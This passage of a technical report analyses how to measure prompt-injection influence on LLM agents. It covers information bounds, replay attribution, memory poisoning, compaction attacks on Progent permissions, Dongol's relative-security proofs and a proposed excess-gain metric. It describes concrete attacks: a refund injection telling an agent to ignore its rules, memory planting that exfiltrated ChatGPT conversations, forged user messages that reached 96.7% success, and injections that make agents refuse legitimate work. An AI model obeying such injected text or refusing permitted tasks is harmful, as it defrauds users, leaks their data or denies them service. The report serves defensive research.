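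For separate inputs, their theorems also require a gain function that makes a pair of guesses worthless whenever either guess is worthless. An attack that succeeds if either of two payments goes through wouldn't meet this condition. The theorems also cover only ratios of gains, and Kawamoto and colleagues expected that extending them to differences would not be trivial. Harm-weighted influence is a difference, so these theorems don't show how to add it up.

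Differential privacy has a simpler rule, which adds up the limits on each step. Suppose that changing the untrusted text can change the probability of each possible step by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever happened earlier. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it, so over k steps it can change by a factor of at most e^(kε), even if the steps depend on each other. If each step also allows a small additional difference δ, the standard rule adds up the δs too.

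With ε = 0.1 per step, the bound over thirty steps allows a probability to grow by a factor of e³ ≈ 20, which could raise the probability of a payment from 0.1% to 2%. With ε = 1, the allowed factor is about 10 trillion, which gives no protection.

### Twenty answers and thirty steps

Suppose a planner asks a restricted model twenty yes-or-no questions about untrusted text. The answers can carry up to 20 bits, so an attacker who controls them could steer a deterministic planner into one of at most 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 trajectories. That is enough to spell any four-letter name, if the planner's questions allow it. The limit holds even if each answer determines the next question, because each answer can at most double the number of possible trajectories. If the planner uses all twenty answers to make one yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve an invoice, the influence on that decision is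 at most 1 bit because it has only two possible outcomes.

Adding up the risk of a hijack requires stronger assumptions. If each of 30 independent steps has a 1% chance of hijacking the agent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%. The same calculation applies to repeated attack attempts. To keep the total below 1%, the chance per step would have to be about 0.03%.

If the steps aren't independent, the share of tasks that go wrong at one or more steps could be anywhere from 1% to 30%. It would be 1% if the same 1% of tasks went wrong at every step, and 30% if no task went wrong at more than one step.

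### How agents break the assumptions

In an agent, one step's output becomes part of the next step's input. Kawamoto and colleagues show why this matters with a channel that outputs a random bit, then outputs that bit xor the secret. Neither output reveals anything alone, but together they reveal the whole secret. An agent could do the same with two folders. It chooses one at random, then saves a report in that folder if an email tells it to and in the other if not. Each choice alone looks random, with or without the email's instruction. To detect the influence, a tester would have to measure the email's effect on the second choice given the first. Smith's 2012 talk *Some Recent Results on Min-Entropy Leakage* also covered bounds for adaptive composition, one way of combining channels.

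An early injection can also influence what the agent reads next. Suppose an agent follows a misleading link 20% of the time, and the linked page hijacks the agent on half of those visits. The link creates a 10% risk of hijack, but a test of the first page alone would record only a click. A per-step rate measured on ordinary pages wouldn't apply to a page the attacker has steered the agent to.

The chain rule fails if the agent can bypass the narrow step. A restricted model might reduce an email to one yes-or-no answer, but this doesn't limit the email's influence if the planner later opens the email with another tool. Stored memory can also let text that influenced one session enter another without passing through the original check.

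### Changing one step and running the agent again

A more direct way to measure a step's influence is to change it and let the agent continue from there. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Blaming the step that issued the refund would be misleading, because the agent had already decided one step earlier.

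Shah's method restores the agent's state before a step, asks the same model to choose again, and lets the agent finish. It repeats this many times and compares how often the bad outcome occurs. Choosing again at an early step also means redoing every step after it, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. The method therefore picks the latest step whose measured effect is clearly different from zero, after which choosing again no longer prevents the bad outcome.

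This rule can't divide responsibility between steps. Suppose a failure happens only when two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so it reduces the chance of failure from 100% to 9%, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second reduces it to 30%, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, but redrawing both steps has an effect of only 0.91.

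For such cases, Shah uses Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every combination of other steps that could be held fixed. In a test with this structure, the two steps received 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct value of 0.455 for each. But Shah checked the method's accuracy only on artificial processes with known causes.

Redrawing decisions also measures something different from the influence of an injection. If the support agent obeys the message every time, redrawing its decision always produces a refund, so every step has a measured effect of 0. Shah's tool can also replace a tool result, which would be a better test here. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) makes a similar change with search agents. It deletes one of ten retrieved documents at one search step, replays the agent from that point, and repeats this for every document and every step. It attributes any later difference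 to the deleted document, which is safe only if a replay without the deletion would have matched the original run exactly.

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, shows that agents often don't repeat themselves, even with the usual sampling randomness turned off. The experiment used coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. It stopped runs 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the environment, and continued each run once with the same model and once with a different one. The two models were versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much the later actions differed from the original run, from 0% for identical to 100% for completely different:

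| Original model and replacement | Point of change | Same model continues | Other model continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, then large | 30% | 67% | 94% |
| Small, then large | 70% | 49% | 75% |
| Large, then small | 30% | 23% | 90% |
| Large, then small | 70% | 16% | 61% |

Without the same-model runs, a researcher might attribute all of the 94% in the first row to the change of model, when most of that difference appears even when the model stays the same. Gonuguntla traces the small model's high figures to how its server ran it. A study of injected text would need the same kind of control.

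Different actions also didn't usually change the outcome. The final result changed in 5 of the 358 runs that switched models and in none of the 359 that didn't. But the agents solved at most 3% of the original tasks, so few runs could have gone from success to failure. The experiment is evidence about how changes spread through a run, but it doesn't show how far an injection would spread.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) replaces one action, lets the agent continue five times, and measures the success rate. It then subtracts the success rate of a control, five continuations from the original action. With five continuations in each set, the result can only change in steps of 20 percentage points, which is too coarse to detect a small influence.

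### Influence through stored memory

Replays usually end with the task, but an injection in an agent's memory can affect later tasks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in the ChatGPT app for macOS. An untrusted document or website could plant instructions in the app's long-term memory, and those instructions made the app send all the user's later conversations to the attacker.

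Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which such text gets stored:

- Outside content directly tells the agent to remember something.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save anything relevant, and the attacker's text seems relevant.
- The agent summarises a long conversation and includes the attacker's text.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure that includes a step the attacker added.

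The attacker doesn't need direct access to the memory. Repeating a claim in several places can make it seem important enough to include in a summary. A long document can fill the context and trigger the summary while the claim is still there. Some attacks contain only a false fact, so a defence that looks for suspicious instructions will miss them.

Dash and colleagues tested attacks on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, and reported an average success rate of 50.46%. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's instruction, or a paraphrase of it, entered the agent's memory, whether or not the agent later acted on it. Agents that stored and retrieved memories more readily were easier to attack.

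A few stored entries can also have a disproportionate effect. *SMSR* (2026) cites an attack called MemoryGraft in which 10 poisoned entries in a store of 110 (9%) led to 48% poisoned retrieval. Adding legitimate entries dilutes such attacks.

Memory makes the per-session calculation misleading. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of being hijacked in each of 30 sessions. Without memory, the expected number of hijacked sessions is 0.3. If the first hijack also plants an instruction that takes over every later session, the expected number rises to 4.2, although the chance of at least one hijack is 26% in both cases.

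### When a summary replaces the conversation

Long conversations eventually exceed what a model can read, so many agents use compaction, in which a model summarises the earlier turns and the agent continues from the summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines how compaction affects defences that derive an agent's permissions from the user's request. Fei and colleagues mainly tested Progent, set up so that a model wrote a new list of permitted actions for each request. Progent takes the latest user message as the request. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the summary appeared as a user message.

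In one experiment, they took banking tasks from AgentDojo in which the agent had already read an injection. They then changed what Progent read when the user asked the agent to continue:

| Text Progent read | New permissions | Permissions named the attacker's account | Permissions allowed the attacker's transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up message only | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| User's request, restated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
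| Summary as a user message | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Summary as a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

The same summary did not weaken the permissions when it arrived as a tool result, so its position mattered as well as its content. In a larger test, the attacker's action succeeded in 31 of 100 cases after compaction when Progent was in use, compared with 33 without any defence.

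Newer models were good at recognising injected instructions. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 kept the attacker's account or address in 220 summaries and marked it as suspicious in 219 of them. They did much worse when the attacker's text was written as plain data rather than as instructions. In another test, the user gave a landlord's account number and a notice stated a different one. After compaction, the user asked to pay the rent. When a model wrote permissions based on the summary, they allowed payment to the notice's account in 91% of cases with one model and 59% with another. Permissions based only on the user's words never allowed this. When an agent acted on permissions from the summary, it paid the notice's account in 33 of 80 cases.

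Fei and colleagues prove a limit that helps explain this. Let p_L be the chance that a system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the chance that it accepts one from a forged record. If the system sees only text, without reliable information about who wrote each part, then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

where P_L and P_A are the distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases, and TV is the total variation distance. If the distance is 0.2 and the system accepts 90% of legitimate values, it must accept at least 70% of forged ones. A perfect imitation reduces the distance to 0, and no better summary or text filter can then separate the two.

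The summary also shows where the chain rule works. If an account number isn't in the summary or the list of tools, the model that writes the permissions can include it only by chance. Fei and colleagues show that the probability that a policy of ℓ characters contains a random identifier with h bits of uncertainty is at most ℓ² · 2^(−h). For a 2,000-character policy and a random 18-digit account number, the bound is 4 in a trillion. In their main experiments, 918 summaries omitted the attacker's identifier, and none of the resulting policies contained it.

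But the agent could still get the account number elsewhere. Of 410 banking policies written from summaries without the attacker's account, 78 still allowed the transfer, for example by leaving the recipient open. Fei and colleagues ran the agent in 80 cases where the policy allowed the attacker's action even though the summary omitted the account. The agent carried out the action in 26, each time after rereading the poisoned item and finding the account there.

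### Why taint marks spread

Strict taint tracking covers these routes but causes label creep. *APPA* (2026), for example, gives a trajectory the lowest trust level of any data that has entered it, and reading a trusted file later can't raise that level.

If each of an agent's steps has an independent 10% chance of reading untrusted text, the agent has only about a 4% chance of reaching step 31 without a mark. Memory carries the mark into other sessions. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes how one web page excerpt can taint everything an agent stores from a session if each stored item inherits the session's worst label. A rule against taking privileged actions based on marked data will eventually block almost all of those actions.

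*AgentKernel* instead labels each stored item according to the sources that support it. This keeps more of the memory usable, but an attacker can write text that blurs the boundaries between sources, so that an item gets too trusted a label. The auditing tool by Cai and colleagues gives each mark a confidence score from 0 to 1, but this score doesn't measure the amount of influence. Multiplying scores of 0.9 over ten steps would give 0.35, even if the original injection still completely determined the agent's action.

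### Resetting or budgeting influence

To remove a mark safely, a system has to return to data that the untrusted text couldn't have affected. Asking the model whether its context is clean isn't enough, because an injection could influence the answer. *SafeFlow* (2026) therefore doesn't let model-written explanations clear a mark. *APPA* lets a classifier assign a trust level to unlabelled data, but only up to a preset ceiling. Its guarantee still assumes that the classifier never assigns more trust than a complete manual labelling would.

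Fei and colleagues reset only the part of the system that decides permissions. Their gate attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and copies the message unchanged through compaction. It then checks that no message is missing, altered or out of order. The model that writes the permissions sees only these messages, while the agent still reads the summary. If any check fails, the agent gets no permissions, so an attacker may be able to stop the task but can't rewrite the request.

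When the agent read the summary and the gate was in use, successful attacks fell from 7 to 0 across 40 attacked cases. Presenting the summary as a tool result without the gate also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 18 user tasks, compared with 19 when the gate was added. The gate's advantage is clearer when a follow-up such as "pay this month's rent" doesn't repeat the account number. Without the user's earlier messages, the permissions didn't restrict who could be paid in any of these tests. The gate doesn't help establish whether an account number is genuine if the user left the choice of account to a document.

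Resetting the agent itself would require more. It would have to discard the summary, its own notes, and any memories and files that the untrusted text affected, and avoid rereading the original text. It could keep the user's messages but would probably have to repeat much of its work.

A budget would instead allow a limited amount of influence. The system could add up the capacity of each restricted answer, then stop or ask the user when the total reached a limit. With a limit of 10 bits, the planner could receive ten yes-or-no answers or three choices from eight. The system would have to count every route from untrusted text to the planner, including memory and files, and carry the total over between sessions that share a memory. Otherwise an attacker could spread an instruction over several sessions. An attacker might also use up the budget by writing text that takes many questions to interpret.

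The budget would also have to be large enough for the user's task. An assistant that approves or rejects 30 invoices needs 30 bits. If all 30 invoices are over the approval limit, an attacker could use the same 30 bits to get every one of them paid.

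## Defining partial injection by comparison with an agent that ignores injected instructions

A budget in bits doesn't distinguish 30 honest verdicts from 30 hijacked ones. Dongol avoids this problem by comparing the real agent with a reference agent that does the same task but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. Under this definition, which Dongol calls relative security, the agent is secure if an attacker can't learn anything from it that they couldn't learn from the reference agent. The idea comes from research on processors that run program instructions before it is clear whether they are needed. This can leak secrets that the same program wouldn't leak if its instructions ran in order.

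The definition covers agents with a fixed plan. A trusted planner writes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a monitor allows or denies each tool call. The real agent and the comparison agent have the same plan and monitor, but only the real agent's model can follow injected instructions.

A leak is a pair of runs in which the user's secrets differ and the attacker sends the same content but sees different results, and so can tell the two secrets apart. An agent is relatively secure if, for every leak it has, the reference agent also has a leak between the same two secrets. The attacker may send the reference agent different content to produce that leak.

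In Dongol's meeting-reply example, a user allows an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker writes "send your calendar" without requesting a meeting, and the assistant obeys. The reference agent would send nothing in reply to that email, but it would send the calendar in reply to a genuine request. The injection therefore reveals nothing that a genuine request wouldn't, so the assistant is relatively secure.

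In the reset-code example, the assistant can also see a private reset code, and the attacker adds "also include the reset code". No email could make the reference agent send the code, so the assistant isn't relatively secure. The assistant obeys an injection in both examples, but only the one in the reset-code example reveals something that honest use of the assistant wouldn't.

### Revoking tools and checking the proofs

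Suppose an agent looks up a user's account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary. An instruction in the email could make the agent fetch a web address containing the account number, which would send the number to the attacker. The monitor can prevent this by revoking the fetch tool when the agent reads the email.

Dongol proves a general version of this result. If, by the first untrusted read, the monitor has permanently revoked every tool an injection can call, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. In the proof, the reference agent waits whenever the monitor denies an injected call, and the two agents otherwise take the same steps. The theorem assumes that each injection is a single tool call and that when the model obeys doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their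 timing.

Revoking the tools later leaves time for an attack. If the agent reads the email, then a secret, and only then loses its send tool, an injection can make it send the secret before the tool is revoked. Even if the agent loses the tool between the two reads, the injection can first make it send any private data already in its memory.

The protection also stops an agent from replying to the email when its task requires a reply, because the agent no longer has its send tool. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, since the reference agent loses the tool too. A monitor that denies every call makes any agent relatively secure, so developers have to measure task completion separately.

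Dongol used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to reach verdicts on 25 small agents. Ten were secure against the attacks considered, nine leaked, and the other six depended on conditions such as what the attacker could see. These are some of the verdicts:

| Protection | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| User approves the next message, whatever it says | Leaks | An injection can use the approval to send a secret |
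| User approves the exact message | Secure unless the attacker sees timing | An injection can send only the approved text |
| One message allowed, sent after reading the email | Leaks | An injection can use up the allowance first |
| One message allowed, sent before reading the email | Secure | The allowance is gone before an injection arrives |
| Prompt marks the email as untrusted | Leaks unless the model respects the marking | The attacker can choose a model behaviour that ignores it |

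Dongol also modelled the ChatGPT memory flaw, in which a stored instruction caused ChatGPT to send later conversations to an attacker. Restoring tools at the start of each session did not prevent the attack, because the agent then loaded the instruction from memory. Treating every memory load as an untrusted read fixed the problem.

Claude Code helped write the proofs, and Isabelle checked them all. Isabelle's check is good evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not that a real agent satisfies those assumptions. Several of the secure verdicts cover only the specific attack in the example. For instance, the meeting-reply verdict covers only the attack "send your calendar".

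### What relative security leaves out

An agent whose model chooses each tool call as it goes has no fixed plan, so Dongol has no reference agent to compare it with. The comparison therefore excludes many of the context-dependent tasks that users want agents for.

Relative security also covers only leaks. Paying a fraudulent invoice reveals none of the user's secrets, so an invoice assistant that always obeys "approve this" can satisfy relative security. The definition can also miss attacks that stop an agent from working. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies injected content that makes an agent refuse legitimate tasks, which can harm the user without leaking anything.

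The definition also doesn't quantify influence. Dongol lets the attacker choose how the model behaves, so a model that obeys one time in a thousand gets the same verdict as one that always obeys. The verdict also doesn't depend on how much is leaked. Suppose an agent's plan is to read one guess at a secret and reply whether it is right, but an injection makes the agent send the whole secret. In the reference agent, the attacker could tell any two secrets apart by guessing one of them, so the hijacked agent is relatively secure. With 1,024 equally likely secrets, though, the planned reply reveals about 0.01 bits on average, while the injection reveals 10.

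Dongol gives a stricter version that rejects this agent by requiring that the content sent to the reference agent not depend on the secrets, but the result is still only yes or no. Removing a tool can also unexpectedly make an agent fail relative security. If the plan already sends the attacker a secret, an injection that sends the same secret another way doesn't count as a leak. If a developer then removes the tool the plan uses, the plan no longer discloses the secret, so the injected disclosure does count.

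### Prompt injection as a broken norm

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) proposes a definition of prompt injection that doesn't need a reference agent. It uses contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its context. A norm specifies who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type it is, and under what conditions it may flow. The paper extends this to an agent's actions and defines prompt injection as a violation of these norms.

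In one example, someone requests a travel refund by email and says that the department head has approved it. The email may contain no hidden instruction. The agent must determine whether the approval is real. If it ignores every such claim, it will also ignore genuine approvals.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines prompt injection only for cases where the agent already knows which inputs to trust. This makes the problem easier to study but excludes requests such as "do what the email asks", where the agent has to work out from context which inputs to trust.

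*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines an indirect injection as a case where an agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe, "bake at 350°F" is therefore not an injection, but "email all customer data" is. The definition relies on ideal functions that give yes-or-no answers about whether each input acted as an instruction and whether an action serves the task.

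Siu and colleagues' formula also conflicts with one of their examples, in which an agent ordering ingredients finds an instruction on a recipe website to use a particular payment card. They call this a security violation because only the user should choose the card. But they also treat the purchase as serving the user's task, and when an action does that, their formula allows the instruction to come from any source.

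### Must agents always remain vulnerable?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. Their formal argument considers two situations in which the agent has exactly the same information, but the action is appropriate in one and an attacker has forged the evidence in the other. If the agent acts with probability p, it falls for the attack with probability p and wrongly refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − p. The two error rates sum to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

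This is the limit that Fei and colleagues prove for genuine and forged records, in the case where the distance between the two is 0. The mathematics is correct, but it does not establish whether such a pair of situations exists for a particular agent, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. If the agent can check the claim, the situations are no longer identical. The theorem also allows an agent to avoid every attack by always refusing. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its theorem, which supports only the claim that an agent facing such a pair must risk one error or the other.

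Their experiments show that current agents often fail even when better evidence could be available. They tested an email assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 150 scenarios where the user's request didn't authorise sending anything. Unoptimised emails made it send a message in 0.67% of cases, while an automated attacker that revised its emails after each failure succeeded in 96.7%. The attacker's most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email.

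But a system could check for that message in the user's sent mail, or accept permission only through the user's own channel. If the user asked only for a summary, a monitor could revoke the send tool, which would stop all these attacks without affecting the summary. Revoking the tool would also block a reply that the user had authorised in an earlier email. That trade-off follows from the argument, but many users would probably accept it.

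Clearer instructions also helped, because some of the apparent ambiguity came from what the user had not specified. In another test, a colleague's email combined an authorised internal task with an unauthorised request to write to an outside contact. GPT-5.4 wrote to the contact in 34% of scenarios, but in none once the user had said that external messages needed approval. For GPT-5.2, the rate fell from 65% to 12%.

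The argument is more convincing for the forged invoice that got past ARGUS, the defence by Weng and colleagues. A careful employee with the same documents might also have paid. The attack seems closer to ordinary fraud than to prompt injection, because the agent could be deceived while obeying only its user.

### A graded definition

The following definition is this report's own proposal, and it hasn't been tested. It keeps Dongol's reference agent but compares what the attacker gains instead of what the attacker can distinguish:

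excess gain = max over u of G(real agent, u) − max over v of G(reference agent, v)

G is the attacker's expected gain, calculated with a gain function, when an agent does the user's task after reading the given content. The first maximum is over everything the attacker could write. The second is over genuine documents, meaning ordinary documents for the task, such as invoices or meeting requests, that contain no instructions to the agent but may contain false claims. Program suppression also compares an agent with an ideal version, but it measures lost information rather than the value of what the agent does.

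In the meeting-reply example, the excess gain is 0 because a genuine request gets the same calendar. In the reset-code example, it is the code's value to the attacker. The definition also covers the injection in the guessing example. An attacker who gets one honest reply and then guesses the secret is right with probability 2/1,024, while the injection reveals the secret for certain. If knowing the secret is worth 1, the excess gain is about 0.998.

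*AgentSecBench* makes a related comparison by randomly giving the agent either an ordinary document or one with an injected request to output a random marker. An output that contains the marker counts as a violation. If producing the marker is worth 1, the attack's excess gain is the violation rate with the injected document minus the rate with the ordinary one.

The reference agent never approves the invoice, so the invoice assistant's excess gain equals its harm-weighted influence, which is 86,400 · r when the amount is fixed at 86,400. An assistant that obeys "approve this" 10% of the time has an excess gain of 8,640.

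An agent can also carry out only part of an injection. Suppose the attacker's best injection asks the assistant to approve the invoice and to email a list of suppliers, which is worth 5,000 to the attacker. The reference agent does neither, so the attacker's whole gain is excess:

| Response to the injection | Excess gain | Share of the gain from full obedience | Attack success rate, both parts required |
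|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Does both parts 10% of the time | 9,140 | 10% | 10% |
| Always approves, never sends the list | 86,400 | 94.5% | 0% |
| Always sends the list, never approves | 5,000 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Always does both parts | 91,400 | 100% | 100% |

An injection could then count as partial if its share is above 0% and below 100%. If two agents each do half the task, the attack success rate misses both, while the excess gain depends on which half each agent does. But the excess gain doesn't distinguish a 10% chance of a large loss from a certain loss one tenth the size, and a user may care about that difference.

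Ordinary fraud can hide an injection under this definition, as it can with harm-weighted influence. If the attacker can choose the amount and the reference agent will pay a fraudulent invoice for 50,000, the excess gain is 0 for the assistant that obeys the injection 10% of the time, and it stays at 0 until the assistant obeys about 58% of the time.

One remedy is to compare each injected document with the same document without the instruction. This gives 8,640 again, but it would also count the meeting reply as an injection, because that email gets no calendar without the instruction. The matched comparison measures how much a particular injection changes the agent's behaviour, so it is better for detecting partial injection. For judging the added risk, it is better to compare the best gains, which shows how much injections help an attacker overall.

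### Comparison with the other measures

The table compares the measures against the four requirements for a useful graded measure:

| Measure | Separates injected from legitimate influence | Holds up against an adaptive attacker | Can be estimated for a real model | Adds up over many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | No | No, it can fall as attacks become more common | Only for very restricted outputs | Yes, if each step accounts for what earlier ones revealed |
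| Suppression | Yes, given a specification | Partly, using the attacker's share | Only for restricted outputs with known correct answers | No simple rule |
| Channel capacity | No | Yes | As an upper limit based on the form of the reply | As an upper limit, if it counts every route |
| Distribution distance | Only if nothing but the injected text changes | Only with a proof covering every attack | For single actions, but rarely for free text | Log-ratio limits add up but soon become too loose |
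| Leave-one-out attribution | No | No, repeated instructions can hide each other | Yes, with token probabilities or a proxy model | No |
| Attack success rate | Yes, if the tester specifies the forbidden outcome | Only as a lower bound on the worst case | Yes | Only by testing whole tasks |
| Excess gain | Yes, given a reference agent and gains | Yes in theory, but tests may miss the best attack | For test tasks with a suitable reference agent | Only by measuring whole tasks |

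Excess gain does well in the first two columns mainly because someone has already supplied the reference agent and the gains.

### Where the definition fails

Building the reference agent is easiest in a test, where the tester adds the injection and therefore has the original document. The SecPO training method by Chen and colleagues relies on this. They describe an ideal model that responds to an injected input as if the injection weren't there, and otherwise behaves like the undefended model. Its output distribution is therefore

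π_ideal(· | injected input) = π_undefended(· | clean input)

They can calculate the right-hand side without building the ideal model, and they use it to train a real one. Similarly, a tester could estimate the reference agent's gain by running the undefended agent on genuine documents. A live system can't make this comparison because it doesn't have a clean copy of each email it receives.

A clean copy helps only if someone can say which instructions should be removed. If the task is "do what the email asks", a reference agent that ignores every instruction in the email can't do it, and any useful action it fails to take could count as excess gain. A reference agent that follows Alice's instructions but not a stranger's would work better, but someone would have to decide who has authority over what. Ahad and colleagues distinguish this kind of authority from influence.

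The result also depends on how readily the reference agent acts on false claims. Suppose an email falsely claims that the department head has approved a refund of 1,000, and the real agent pays it. If the reference agent would also pay it, the excess gain is 0. If the reference agent would check with the department head first and so not pay, the excess gain is 1,000. The first reference agent seems reasonable if a developer wants to measure only obedience to injected instructions, and the second if the developer wants to measure all manipulation by untrusted text.

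As with harm-weighted influence, the gain function misses any harm its author didn't foresee. A developer could write a separate table of gains for each kind of attacker and report the largest excess gain, but would still have to think of each kind. An assistant that rejects every invoice would also score better than the reference agent, even though it is useless to its user. If an attacker could get 50,000 from the reference agent through ordinary fraud, the assistant's excess gain would be −50,000.

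Nobody can test every input an attacker might write, and a weak search can badly underestimate how often attacks could succeed. Chen and colleagues report that Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence, had single-digit attack success rates against fixed attacks but rates above 95% against the strongest adaptive ones. In a test on AgentDojo that allowed 800 attempts per task, the attack success rate was 8.8% for their own model and 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign, but this doesn't show what a better attacker could achieve.

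To measure excess gain, the tester has to find both the best injection against the real agent and the best genuine document against the reference agent. The measured excess gain will be too small if the tester misses the first and too large if they miss the second. For example, if a tester finds an injection worth 60,000 but overlooks ordinary fraud worth 50,000, the measured excess gain is 60,000 instead of 10,000. So unlike an attack success rate, a measured excess gain isn't a reliable lower bound unless the tester knows the most an attacker could gain from the reference agent.
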